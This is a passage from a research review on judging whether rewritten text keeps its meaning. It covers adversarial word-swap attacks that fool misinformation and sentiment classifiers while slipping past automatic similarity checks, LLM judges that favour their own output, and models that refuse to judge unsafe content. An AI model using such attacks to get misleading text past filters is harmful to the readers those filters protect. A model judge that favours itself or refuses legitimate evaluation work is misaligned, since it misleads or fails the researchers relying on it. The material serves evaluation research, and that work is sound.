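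Even so, BERTScore correlated at 0.78 with the share of facts preserved across the 54 texts. Texts that kept half their facts scored higher than those that kept almost none, which is enough to produce a correlation. Someone who knows that the scale effectively starts at 0.8 would not read 0.84 as a good score, but knowing this doesn't help with small differences. When Zou and colleagues kept 40% of the characters, BERTScore ranked three ways of choosing the deletions in the opposite order to the share of names, dates and similar details that survived. The scores differed by less than 0.01, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring method would have gained almost no similarity and lost the most of these details.

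These errors remove much of the content, whereas those in LexFlip change one point and leave the rest. In both cases the score stays high because the text still resembles the original in subject and style. A reconstruction can also contain a small error, as when "general election" became "general Kennedy".

Across all 13 of Baral's scorers, agreement with the students' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.24 with margin size (confidence interval −0.39 to 0.75). Chen and Eger found a correlation of 0.37 between metrics' rankings on standard benchmarks and on their own test. These figures are compatible with a modest link, but one far too weak to justify choosing a metric by its correlation with ratings and assuming it will detect a reversal.

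### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful test would pair every edit that changes the meaning with an edit of about the same size, in the same sentence, that preserves it. For the driver's sentence, changing "must" to "may" would be paired with changing "must" to "has to". Researchers could then subtract the drop in score after the harmless edit from the drop after the harmful one, which would separate a metric's sensitivity to meaning from its sensitivity to any change.

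Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, used nearly this design. They made three harmless and three harmful edits to scientific papers, legislation and news articles. A metric passes on a document only if it scores the harmless version above a summary of the document, and the summary above the harmful version. The highest pass rate, 33%, came from a simple measure of how many characters differ. Of five commercial embedding models, which turn each text into a vector, the best reached 32% and one reached only 1%. Yet all five matched human preferences between summaries better than the simple measures did.

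That rule is questionable, however, because a long article with one reversed claim still contains most of the original information, while a summary leaves most of it out. A metric could reasonably give the altered article the higher score. Comparing only the harmless and harmful versions would be a fairer test.

Researchers can extend such tests to many languages with little effort. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 275. Each item has a sentence in another language and two English sentences, one with the same meaning and one with a single change. The metric should score the correct one higher. None of the embedding models tested was right every time. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Swapping who did what to whom was harder, which is consistent with the insurer and insured example in LexFlip. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs where only one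 sentence had changed than on single sentences, and it tended to be lower for languages with less text online.

Michail and colleagues inspected 200 English pairs from each of three datasets and found that at least 99% had the intended change in meaning, so programs can reliably produce harmful edits. But their method includes no harmless edits in English. It also can't fairly test entailment metrics, because they used an entailment program to discard altered sentences that it judged too close to the original, which leaves mostly changes that such a program can already detect.

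People with the right expertise would still have to confirm that the harmless edits are harmless, since even replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" is harmful in an insurance policy. The set should include edits from real systems as well as templates, because developers could otherwise train a metric to recognise the templates alone. The threshold for accepting an edit should be fixed in advance on other texts, and the results should separately count the harmful edits the metric accepts and the harmless ones it rejects. The set would also have to be much larger than LexFlip to show that a metric rarely misses harmful edits.

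## Whether altered texts that pass automatic checks also pass with readers

Researchers test the robustness of a text classifier by making small changes to a text until the classifier's output changes. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, then labels it positive after someone replaces one word with a synonym. The second label is a mistake only if the altered review is still negative. In some settings the edit also has to be inconspicuous, because a spammer who gets an altered message past a filter gains little if the recipient notices something wrong with it.

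Researchers often leave both checks to programs. Readers of the altered texts find many changes of meaning that the programs miss. The number depends on the kind of edit and on what the researchers ask the readers.

### How programs enforce the assumption

Researchers call a program that makes such edits an attack. It searches for changes that alter the classifier's answer and discards any that break its limits. Typical limits are a minimum similarity between the old and new words' vectors, a minimum similarity between the original and edited sentences, a cap on the share of words changed, and a grammar check.

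These limits preserve different properties of a text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" means the same as the original, but it would make a reader suspicious because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

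How well a similarity limit preserves meaning depends on its threshold. TextFooler, a well-known attack, accepted a replacement word if its vector had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's vector. In one review, it changed the praise "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Like obfuscators that search against a metric, the attack tries many edits and keeps one that the check fails to reject.

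### Thresholds based on human judgement

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful edits from each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The workers saw the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers set the pass mark at an average of 4, which means "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of a second attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

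Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this overstates how much meaning survives, because people tend to call texts similar if most of the words are the same. For example, a rater could reasonably call Version A ("may" instead of "must") similar to the original and still say that its meaning has changed. The researchers report no figures comparing answers to the two questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

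They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They asked people about pairs of words, and about whole passages at five levels of similarity, to find the level at which readers began to agree that the meaning was intact. From the answers, they set similarity thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker.

| Texts | Meaning kept (1–5), before | After | Classifier fooled, before | After |
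|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Reviews of businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold lowered the success rate the most. When the researchers removed it but kept the other limits, the rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker hardly changed the rate.

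The attack tested only some meaning-preserving edits, so its results don't show that classifiers withstand all but 5% to 15% of them. A threshold this strict also rejects good replacements, and the attack could only swap single words, so it could never have tried "has to" for "must". Morris and colleagues say that nobody yet knew how classifiers would perform on full paraphrases that keep the meaning. The stricter edits weren't all sound either. An average of 4.06 leaves room for individual failures, and the business reviews stayed just below the pass mark. The judges also disagreed a good deal. On average, only 5.6 out of ten chose the most popular of the five answers.

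The experiment also changed the ranking of the attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but only because TextFooler accepted worse edits. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones.

### Whether readers notice the edits

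The largest of these reader studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), in which 378 people judged over 3,000 short reviews. Some reviews were original, and others had been altered by one of nine attacks that change words.

1. Each participant read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. For each text they gave the sentiment, rated its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
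2. They read four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and picked that many.
3. They compared those four texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

Participants suspected that 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals had been altered. Morris and colleagues had found nearly the same rates for single sentences from TextFooler, with judges flagging 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals. With the stricter limits, the judges' overall accuracy fell from 69% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

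Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants found 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many to look for. Unclear writing was the main giveaway. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" but only 26% of those they rated "very clear".

Ordinary readers would probably notice less, since these participants knew a computer had altered some of the texts. The researchers chose equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, so the averages don't reflect any attack's typical output.

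A grammar checker cannot replace these readers. It found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants said that the edits had introduced errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report, with surprise, that participants were more suspicious of texts without grammar errors (73%) than of texts with them (45%). They may have reversed the answers, in which case participants were more suspicious of texts with errors. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. The results for individual attacks also suggest a reversal. Texts altered by CLARE, for example, apparently had the most errors when participants read them alone, but the fewest when participants compared them with the originals.

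### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

The label is the category a classifier should assign to a text, such as "negative review" or "traffic law". An edit can change what the text says without changing its label. For example, a topic classifier should label both the original sentence and Version A "traffic law", even though Version A no longer states the driver's duty.

Studies that look only at labels tend to give more favourable results. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiment, participants assigned the correct sentiment to 71.9% of the altered texts. The researchers emphasise the other 28%, but participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the untouched texts, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For four of the nine attacks, participants did not do significantly worse than on the originals. The same participants gave much lower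 ratings for preservation of meaning, on a scale where 2 means that the text "somehow" preserved the meaning and 3 that it "almost" did.

| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | Not applicable |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

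Kuleshov and PWWS got the same rating for meaning, but readers gave the correct label 12 points more often for one than for the other. Correct labels are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the content survived.

Longer texts keep their label more easily when altered. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on 170 film reviews and had three or four people rate each result. Readers still recognised the original sentiment in 82% to 93% of the altered reviews that fooled the classifier, depending on the attack. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers left out texts with an average rating exactly in the middle of the scale. The reviews that kept their sentiment also read almost as naturally as before. Their naturalness ratings, on a five-point scale, fell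 by 0.67 for TextFooler and by 0.20 or less for the other three attacks.

In one of these reviews, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Readers rated the sentiment of the original review 1.9 and the altered one 1.0, the most negative score possible. The rest of the review evidently outweighed the new word or made it sound sarcastic. The edit exposed a real weakness in the classifier, which wrongly labeled the altered review positive. But taken alone, the changed phrase now praises the movie instead of criticizing it.

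Mozes and colleagues also asked 43 people to make such edits by hand while watching the classifier's response, and told them to keep the meaning and grammar intact. The participants fooled the classifier in 49% of cases, but only 58% of their successful edits kept the sentiment. When limited to single-word changes and trying to fool a classifier, people changed the original sentiment more often than the programs did. This is evidence that crudeness is not the only reason the attacks fail.

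Some word swaps do no obvious harm. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) describe an attack that replaced about 3% of the words in film reviews, for example "boredom" with "ennui". They conclude from their own human evaluation that people had difficulty recognising the altered texts.

An altered text can show that a classifier makes mistakes as long as its correct label stays the same. Its meaning must also survive if the aim is to test whether a particular message could get past a filter and still reach its readers. In fact-checking, the two requirements are nearly the same, because changing a name or a date can turn a true claim into a false one.

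### A competition with opposite rankings

The CheckThat! competition of 2024 included a task on fact-checking, among other kinds of misinformation detection. Six teams altered texts to mislead three classifiers, and Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how the organisers scored each altered text:

score = fooled × semantic similarity × character similarity

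"Fooled" is 1 if the classifier changed its answer and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score. The organisers averaged the results over five kinds of text and the three classifiers to produce the leaderboard.

They also had people check 100 successful edits from each team. All of these edits came from fact-checking and targeted the classifier trained to resist attacks. One organiser and one participant compared each altered text with its original and decided whether the edit had preserved the meaning, changed it or produced nonsense. A third person settled disagreements. The first two agreed moderately well (kappa 0.52).

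The last column of the table multiplies the two before it, to estimate how often each team fooled the classifier and kept the meaning.

| Team | Leaderboard place | Semantic similarity | Classifier fooled | Successful edits that kept the meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 5 | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 3 | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | 6 | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
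| Palöri | 4 | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 1 | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 2 | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |

The top two teams on the leaderboard came last with human readers, and the bottom two came first. BLEURT doesn't fully account for this, because leaderboard scores also depend on fooling the classifier and cover other kinds of text. On the task that people checked, the ranking by semantic score alone is almost unrelated to the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.09), rather than reversed.

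*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) compares the automatic semantic scores for the team's own edits, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 across tasks, with the manual figure of 0.11. The automatic score is an average degree of similarity, while the manual figure is the share of texts that readers accepted. An average of 0.82 therefore does not mean that 82% of the edits kept their meaning, and readers rejected about nine in ten despite that average.

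Lewoniewski and colleagues think the main causes are that BLEURT is less sensitive than a human reader and that, for long texts, it scores each sentence against its counterpart and averages the results. Across all tasks, their examples had about six sentences each. If five sentences stay the same and score 1, and the sixth contradicts the original and scores 0.2, the average is 0.87. A person judging whether the meaning of the whole text has changed will reject it.

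The team also examined a subset of the single edits. About half introduced false information, such as changing "professional athlete" to "professional maid". A quarter reversed a statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Another tenth failed in other ways, and only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. The researchers rightly point out that a long text keeps most of its meaning when one sentence changes, but in fact-checking that sentence may be the claim being checked. An edit that reverses a claim may also not be a successful attack. The evidence that refuted the first soundtrack claim supports the second, so a classifier should change its answer.

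*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that readers judged 63% of the TextTrojaners team's edits to have changed the meaning and 30% to make no sense. The team attributes the changes in meaning to a language model that proposed words to fit the surrounding sentence without considering the word being replaced, so it sometimes chose one with the opposite meaning. The team suspects that deleting words caused most of the nonsense.

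SINAI, whose edits kept the meaning 99% of the time, changed characters rather than words. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that readers can miss such edits. The manual check can't confirm this, because the annotators saw the differences highlighted and answered a question about meaning. The organisers acknowledge elsewhere that readers may distrust a message with oddly shaped letters.

### Newer studies

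Readers have since judged some altered texts quite favourably. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), researchers altered untrue accounts so that people or programs would take them for true. About three people rated each account on how well it fitted a short summary of the story. The originals averaged 3.89 and the two kinds of altered account 3.83 and 3.85, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. The sample was large enough to make an average drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, raters compared each account with the summary, not with its original version. An altered account of a weekend away could change the hotel, the weather and the length of the drive and still fit a summary that mentioned none of them.

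Readers can also miss edits they know are there. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing had difficulty locating the synonyms even after being told that a paper had been altered. This is consistent with the earlier results on short reviews, since a few changed words are harder to find in a paper than in a text of at most 50 words.

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (September 2026), Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues found that automatic scores for how natural a rewrite sounds conflicted with readers' ratings. They trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that translation programs would do worse on them. During training, they rewarded it for difficulty, correct grammar, similar length and a similarity of at least 0.70 between the vectors of the original and the rewrite. Ten native German speakers with advanced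 English then rated originals, rewrites by the untrained model and rewrites by the trained one, without knowing which was which. They rated 50 source texts in all, each with its German translations, while a language model judge scored the full test set.

| Measure | Originals | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, language model judge | 82.0 | 91.8 | 87.2 |
| Naturalness, people | 67.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
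| Errors per text, grammar checker | 3.45 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Grammar, people | 69.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| Translation quality, people | 56.5 | 57.6 | 41.3 |

The judge rated both kinds of rewrite more natural than the originals, but people rated them less natural. The grammar checker found far fewer errors in the trained model's rewrites than in the originals, but people rated the rewrites' grammar slightly lower. Zogaj and colleagues suggest that people are more sensitive to odd idioms and nested clauses. They advise against treating the judge's scores as estimates of human opinion.

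Nobody rated whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and the similarity threshold didn't ensure that they did. In the study's example, the original sentence mocks a celebrity's "valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people". The trained model's version has her "slumming it with the common folk", which means mixing with ordinary people, not selling them luxury. This does little harm to the study's main result, because the annotators judged each translation against the rewritten English. But scoring those translations against a reference made from the original sentence would be unfair.

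### What this means for published robustness figures

A published success rate usually gives the share of texts on which the classifier changed its answer, so it should be read as an upper limit on the harm from that attack. The gap between this limit and the true figure varies widely. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers gave the correct label to altered texts about 81% as often as to originals, so a reported success rate of 90% would fall to roughly 73%. In the fact-checking task, OpenFact's rate fell from 100% to 11%.

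The finding that these classifiers are easy to fool still holds after the correction. On about two thirds of the texts, MMU_NLP kept the meaning intact and misled a classifier built to resist attacks. The leaderboard did not rank the most dangerous attacks highest, so a developer who defended only against the top two would have prepared for edits that mostly destroy the meaning.

Bad edits can also undermine attempts to make a classifier more robust. Developers often add altered texts to the training data with their original labels, so if an edit has changed the correct answer, the classifier is trained on a wrong label. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's 7,382 edits lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on the 825 edits from the stricter version did not. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to fool.

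Researchers rarely publish how many texts pass every test at once. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the correct label to 72% of the altered texts and did not suspect 40% of them. Between 12% and 40% of the texts passed both tests, depending on how much those groups overlap. Also requiring the texts to keep their whole meaning would lower the figure further.

A better study would draw its sample at random from all the edits that fooled the classifier, and mix in untouched texts and harmless rewrites. One group of readers would see each text on its own, without knowing that any had been altered. They would label it, answer questions about its content, and only then say whether anything seemed odd. A second group would compare whole texts with their originals and mark every change of meaning. The researchers could then report the share of texts that passed every test,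 and how many of the failures each automatic check had accepted.

A sample of 100 texts can be enough to expose a bad attack. A result of 11% on that sample is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, far below the best teams' 96% and 99%. Telling 96% from 99% would take many more readers.

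## Whether a language model can replace the human judge

Most teams can't afford to have two groups of readers check every batch of altered texts. Many researchers instead give the texts and instructions to a large language model (LLM), and in 2025 more papers on generated text used LLM judges than human ratings. The best current models pass statistical tests for replacing a human annotator on many tasks. But few of those tasks involve checking whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning, and the tests treat the human ratings as correct.

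### How an LLM judge works

A researcher prompts the model with the original, the rewrite and a rubric that defines the quality to judge and what each score means. For the driver's sentence, a 5 might mean that the rewrite keeps every duty, condition and deadline, and a 1 that it would lead a driver to act differently. The model outputs a score, often after a written explanation.

A language model can score one rewrite or choose the better of two. A choice can separate rewrites that would get the same score but, as with human readers, it doesn't show that the better one is acceptable. Models' choices also depend partly on which text comes first (position bias). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental coaching program, avoids this bias by scoring each response in its own prompt.

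A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a 4 one time and a 5 the next. Researchers can run the prompt several times and average the scores, as Baral did with the deepseek-chat judge of legal meaning. They can also read off the probability P(r) that the model gives each possible rating r:

score = Σ r × P(r)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.3 to a 4 and 0.6 to a 5, the score is 4.5. Neither method corrects a mistake that the model makes every time. If it overlooks "may" in Version A on every run, the average of a hundred runs will be wrong too.

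Researchers calibrate a judge using texts that people have already rated. They can put some of these texts in the prompt as examples, revise the rubric until the judge's scores match the human ratings, or fit a formula that predicts those ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model propose criteria, then used fewer than 100 human ratings to fit weights for the resulting scores and some existing metrics. On simplified sentences, this raised the rank correlation with people's ratings (Kendall's tau) from 0.27 to 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.29 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.32 means that the judge and the raters put about 66% of pairs in the same order, so the calibrated judges were still weak.

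### A judge tuned to human ratings of rewrites

Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, calibrated a judge to check rewrites of text from presentation slides. Phi Silica, a small Microsoft language model with 3.3 billion parameters, often changed the meaning before the team trained it for this task, for example by narrowing "obligations" to "debts".

1. People judged rewrites for how much information they kept, how natural they sounded and how concise they were. They accepted changes in word order and vocabulary but strongly penalised even subtle changes in the facts or the implied intent.
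2. The researchers wrote a rubric for GPT-5-Chat and revised it until its judgements followed the same pattern on a separate set of rewrites that people had annotated.
3. GPT-5-Chat scored rewrites of about 1,000 slide texts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including similarity of meaning and absence of invented content. It did not know which model had written them. It also compared Phi Silica's rewrites with its own.

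After training on 93,000 examples, Phi Silica's average score for meaning rose from 4.75 to 4.92, and its score for avoiding invention rose from 4.27 to 4.76. GPT-5-Chat scored its own rewrites almost the same, at 4.94 and 4.79, but in direct comparisons it chose its own rewrite 64% of the time and the trained model's 30%.

Tadimeti and colleagues sensibly based the rubric on human ratings, but they don't report how well the finished judge agreed with people. The judge, GPT-5-Chat, also wrote the 93,000 examples that Phi Silica learned from, so some of the improvement may come from imitating the judge's style. Only new human ratings could show how much of it is a real gain in accuracy.

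The researchers also misjudged a rewrite. They praised the trained model for turning "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New" into "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade". But "Incompatible" changes the meaning of "Not Interchangeable", because two parts that can't replace each other may still work together.

### The case for replacing people

An LLM judge can compare a whole document with its source. It needs no reference text, and nobody has to pair up the sentences, which was one of the obstacles to automatic scoring at PAN. Researchers can also change the rubric for each use, so the same model can apply a strict standard to an insurance clause and a looser one to a brochure.

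Some language models agree with human judges about as well as people agree with each other. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites early work in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences about chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested GPT-4o on QAGS, a set of human judgements about whether summaries are consistent with their source articles. GPT-4o's kappa with the raters' combined verdict was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for a single rater. This task resembles checking a rewrite for invented content.

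Larger models also tend to judge better. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested six Qwen2.5 models as judges of summaries. The average correlation with expert ratings was 0.13 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.55 for the largest (32 billion). Defenders of LLM judges can reasonably add that much of the evidence against such judges comes from models that developers have since replaced.

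### Why beating one rater is not enough

Baral's deepseek-chat judge predicted the law students' average ratings better than a single student did. Each student's rating contains personal errors, and a model can predict the average well just by making fewer of them, so this result doesn't show that the model judges legal meaning better than a law student does.

Suppose each rating is the sum of an opinion that all raters share and a personal error, and the two have equal variance. One rater will then correlate at about 0.63 with the average of four others. A judge that reproduced the shared opinion with no personal error would reach 0.89, a higher correlation than any rater's, even if the shared opinion were wrong because all the raters had overlooked a word such as "may".

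The deepseek-chat judge probably didn't predict the students' average any better than a second panel of five students would have. It also scored clauses too high when their legal effect had changed, a problem that wasn't visible from its high correlation.

The comparison is even less fair when researchers compare the judge with the average human rating but compare people only with each other. In the same example, a judge as error-prone as a person would correlate at 0.50 with each rater and at 0.65 with the average of five. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in three software studies, where people had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. It compared each person with the median of the other raters. The best judges from the original studies (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) all did worse than people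 overall.

He and colleagues also explain why model judges can seem to beat people on the texts that people dispute most. Researchers select those texts because the raters disagreed, so those raters are bound to have low agreement on them, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection. For judgments of whether code summaries had adequate content, the team replaced GPT-4-turbo with a person whose ratings also hadn't been used to select the texts, and that person showed the same apparent advantage.

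Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges, although the human results show that improvement was possible. This counts strongly against the view that each new generation of models will judge better, but the study covers only software.

### How agreement varies with the task and the question

Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 datasets, giving them the human raters' original instructions where available. The table compares GPT-4o with a single rater on some of these datasets. Both figures measure agreement with the raters' combined judgement, using kappa for categories and rank correlation for graded scores.

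| What the raters judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-written recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in Topical Chat | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o's averages, a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, would poorly predict its results on any of these tasks. Models often refused to judge unsafe content, and the researchers replaced each unusable answer with a random rating, which pulls agreement towards zero but can't explain a negative figure. All 11 models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, which most researchers want to evaluate.

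Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. Yang and colleagues had researchers go through 70 papers by hand and collect comparisons between model judges and people. The median correlation for overall quality was moderately high, but for fluency and coherence it was near or below 0.4, with large differences between papers. The low correlation for fluency may be partly because modern systems nearly always write fluently. When almost every text deserves a high score, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and two people might not agree much better than a model and a person do. Still, a model may match people on overall quality without being able to check meaning.

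### When only the wording changes

A judge that measures content should give a text the same score after it is faithfully reworded. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 674 peer reviews of machine learning papers. Language models had produced six versions of each review, 4,044 in all, changing the wording but keeping the criticisms and recommendations. GPT-5-mini scored the reviews on 29 metrics, each a published prompt for judging a quality such as fairness or depth of analysis.

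They ran two statistical tests on each metric, one to detect a systematic shift in scores and one to check whether the average shift was negligible. They defined negligible as less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the score changes. Scores shifted on 23 metrics, and the other six passed the test for a negligible shift.

Most of the metrics that shifted gave the reworded reviews higher scores, and one overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100. A group of metrics comparing each review with a human-written one gave lower scores, and the score for analytical depth fell by 1.2 points out of 10. The rewrites seem faithful enough for the test. Graduate students compared 50 pairs and said in 94% of their answers that both versions would give the paper's author equivalent feedback.

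The count of 23 includes some trivial shifts, because the definition of negligible depends on how much each metric's scores vary. One kind of relevance counted as shifted even though its scores rose by only 0.012 on a five-point scale. The number of actionable insights that GPT-5-mini found in a review counted as stable because it fell by only 0.3 on average. But the changes had a standard deviation of almost five insights, so the count for a single review could change a lot.

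Amirshahi and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini-2.5-Flash and got the same classification for 24 of the 29 metrics, but three of the five that changed were among the six stable ones. They found that the stable metrics mostly concerned concrete content, such as whether a review discusses a paper's methods. This suggests that the questions in a rubric for meaning should be about particular duties, names and amounts instead of a general impression.

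A language model judge can wrongly change its score when only the style has changed, or wrongly keep its score when the meaning has changed. The second mistake is worse for checking meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both in seven judges. They edited scientific claims to go further than the evidence, had people confirm the direction of each change, and made other edits that affected only style. They set the judges' cut-offs so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after style edits. At those cut-offs, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after style edits, but only 31.9% changed after edits that overstated the evidence.

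The judges were worst at noticing when a claim became more certain, as when an edit removes the "may" from "may improve performance". They did about 12 percentage points better when an edit extended the claim to more situations. However, they scored each version separately, and a judge that sees the original beside the rewrite would probably notice more.

### Judges that favour their own output

A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, so counting how often it picks its own answer doesn't establish bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares where a judge ranks its own answer with where other judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the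 names does little to reduce the bias.

The bias varies between models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that accept images as well as text, found it relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. A comparison with human raters gives weaker evidence of this variation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge scored output from GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did and output from Claude models 0.15 points higher, but the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

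Using a different model as the judge may not be enough to avoid bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) considers the risk greatest when the same model produces the rewrite and the score, as GPT-5-Chat did in its comparisons with Phi Silica. It recommends a judge from another family, a random order of texts and a human check of each quality. It also recommends reporting how many bad texts the judge catches and how many good ones it accepts, rather than only a correlation.

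### Statistical tests for replacing an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 texts. Researchers leave out one person at a time and count how often the judge is at least as close to the remaining raters as that person is, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge. The judge beats that person if the data clearly support

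judge's share > person's share − ε

and it passes if it beats at least half of the people. The allowance ε reflects the money that a model saves, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore pass while being worse than the people it replaces. For example, it can beat an expert by being at least as close on 70% of texts when the expert is at least as close on 85%.

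Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. On ratings of summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. Consistency with the source is the closest of the four to meaning preservation.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that also works when different people have rated different texts. It takes three people's ratings of each text, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) before and after. The model passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. A 10% increase would bring it to 0.44, so the mixed group's alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

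Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of the judge-dataset pairs, 47% passed with the best of up to five ways of prompting each judge, and 35% passed with one standard way. Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

They could also check the test itself, because one set of images came with the correct labels. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

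Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and at least five of their datasets fall below that. A model can also do poorly when people agree closely. On one dataset, people had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with Gemini-3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.57.

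The dataset most relevant to meaning is ChaosNLI, in which people judged whether one sentence entails another. Gemini-3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.31. It appears to be about as good as a typical rater at this task, though that is not a demanding standard when raters agree so little.

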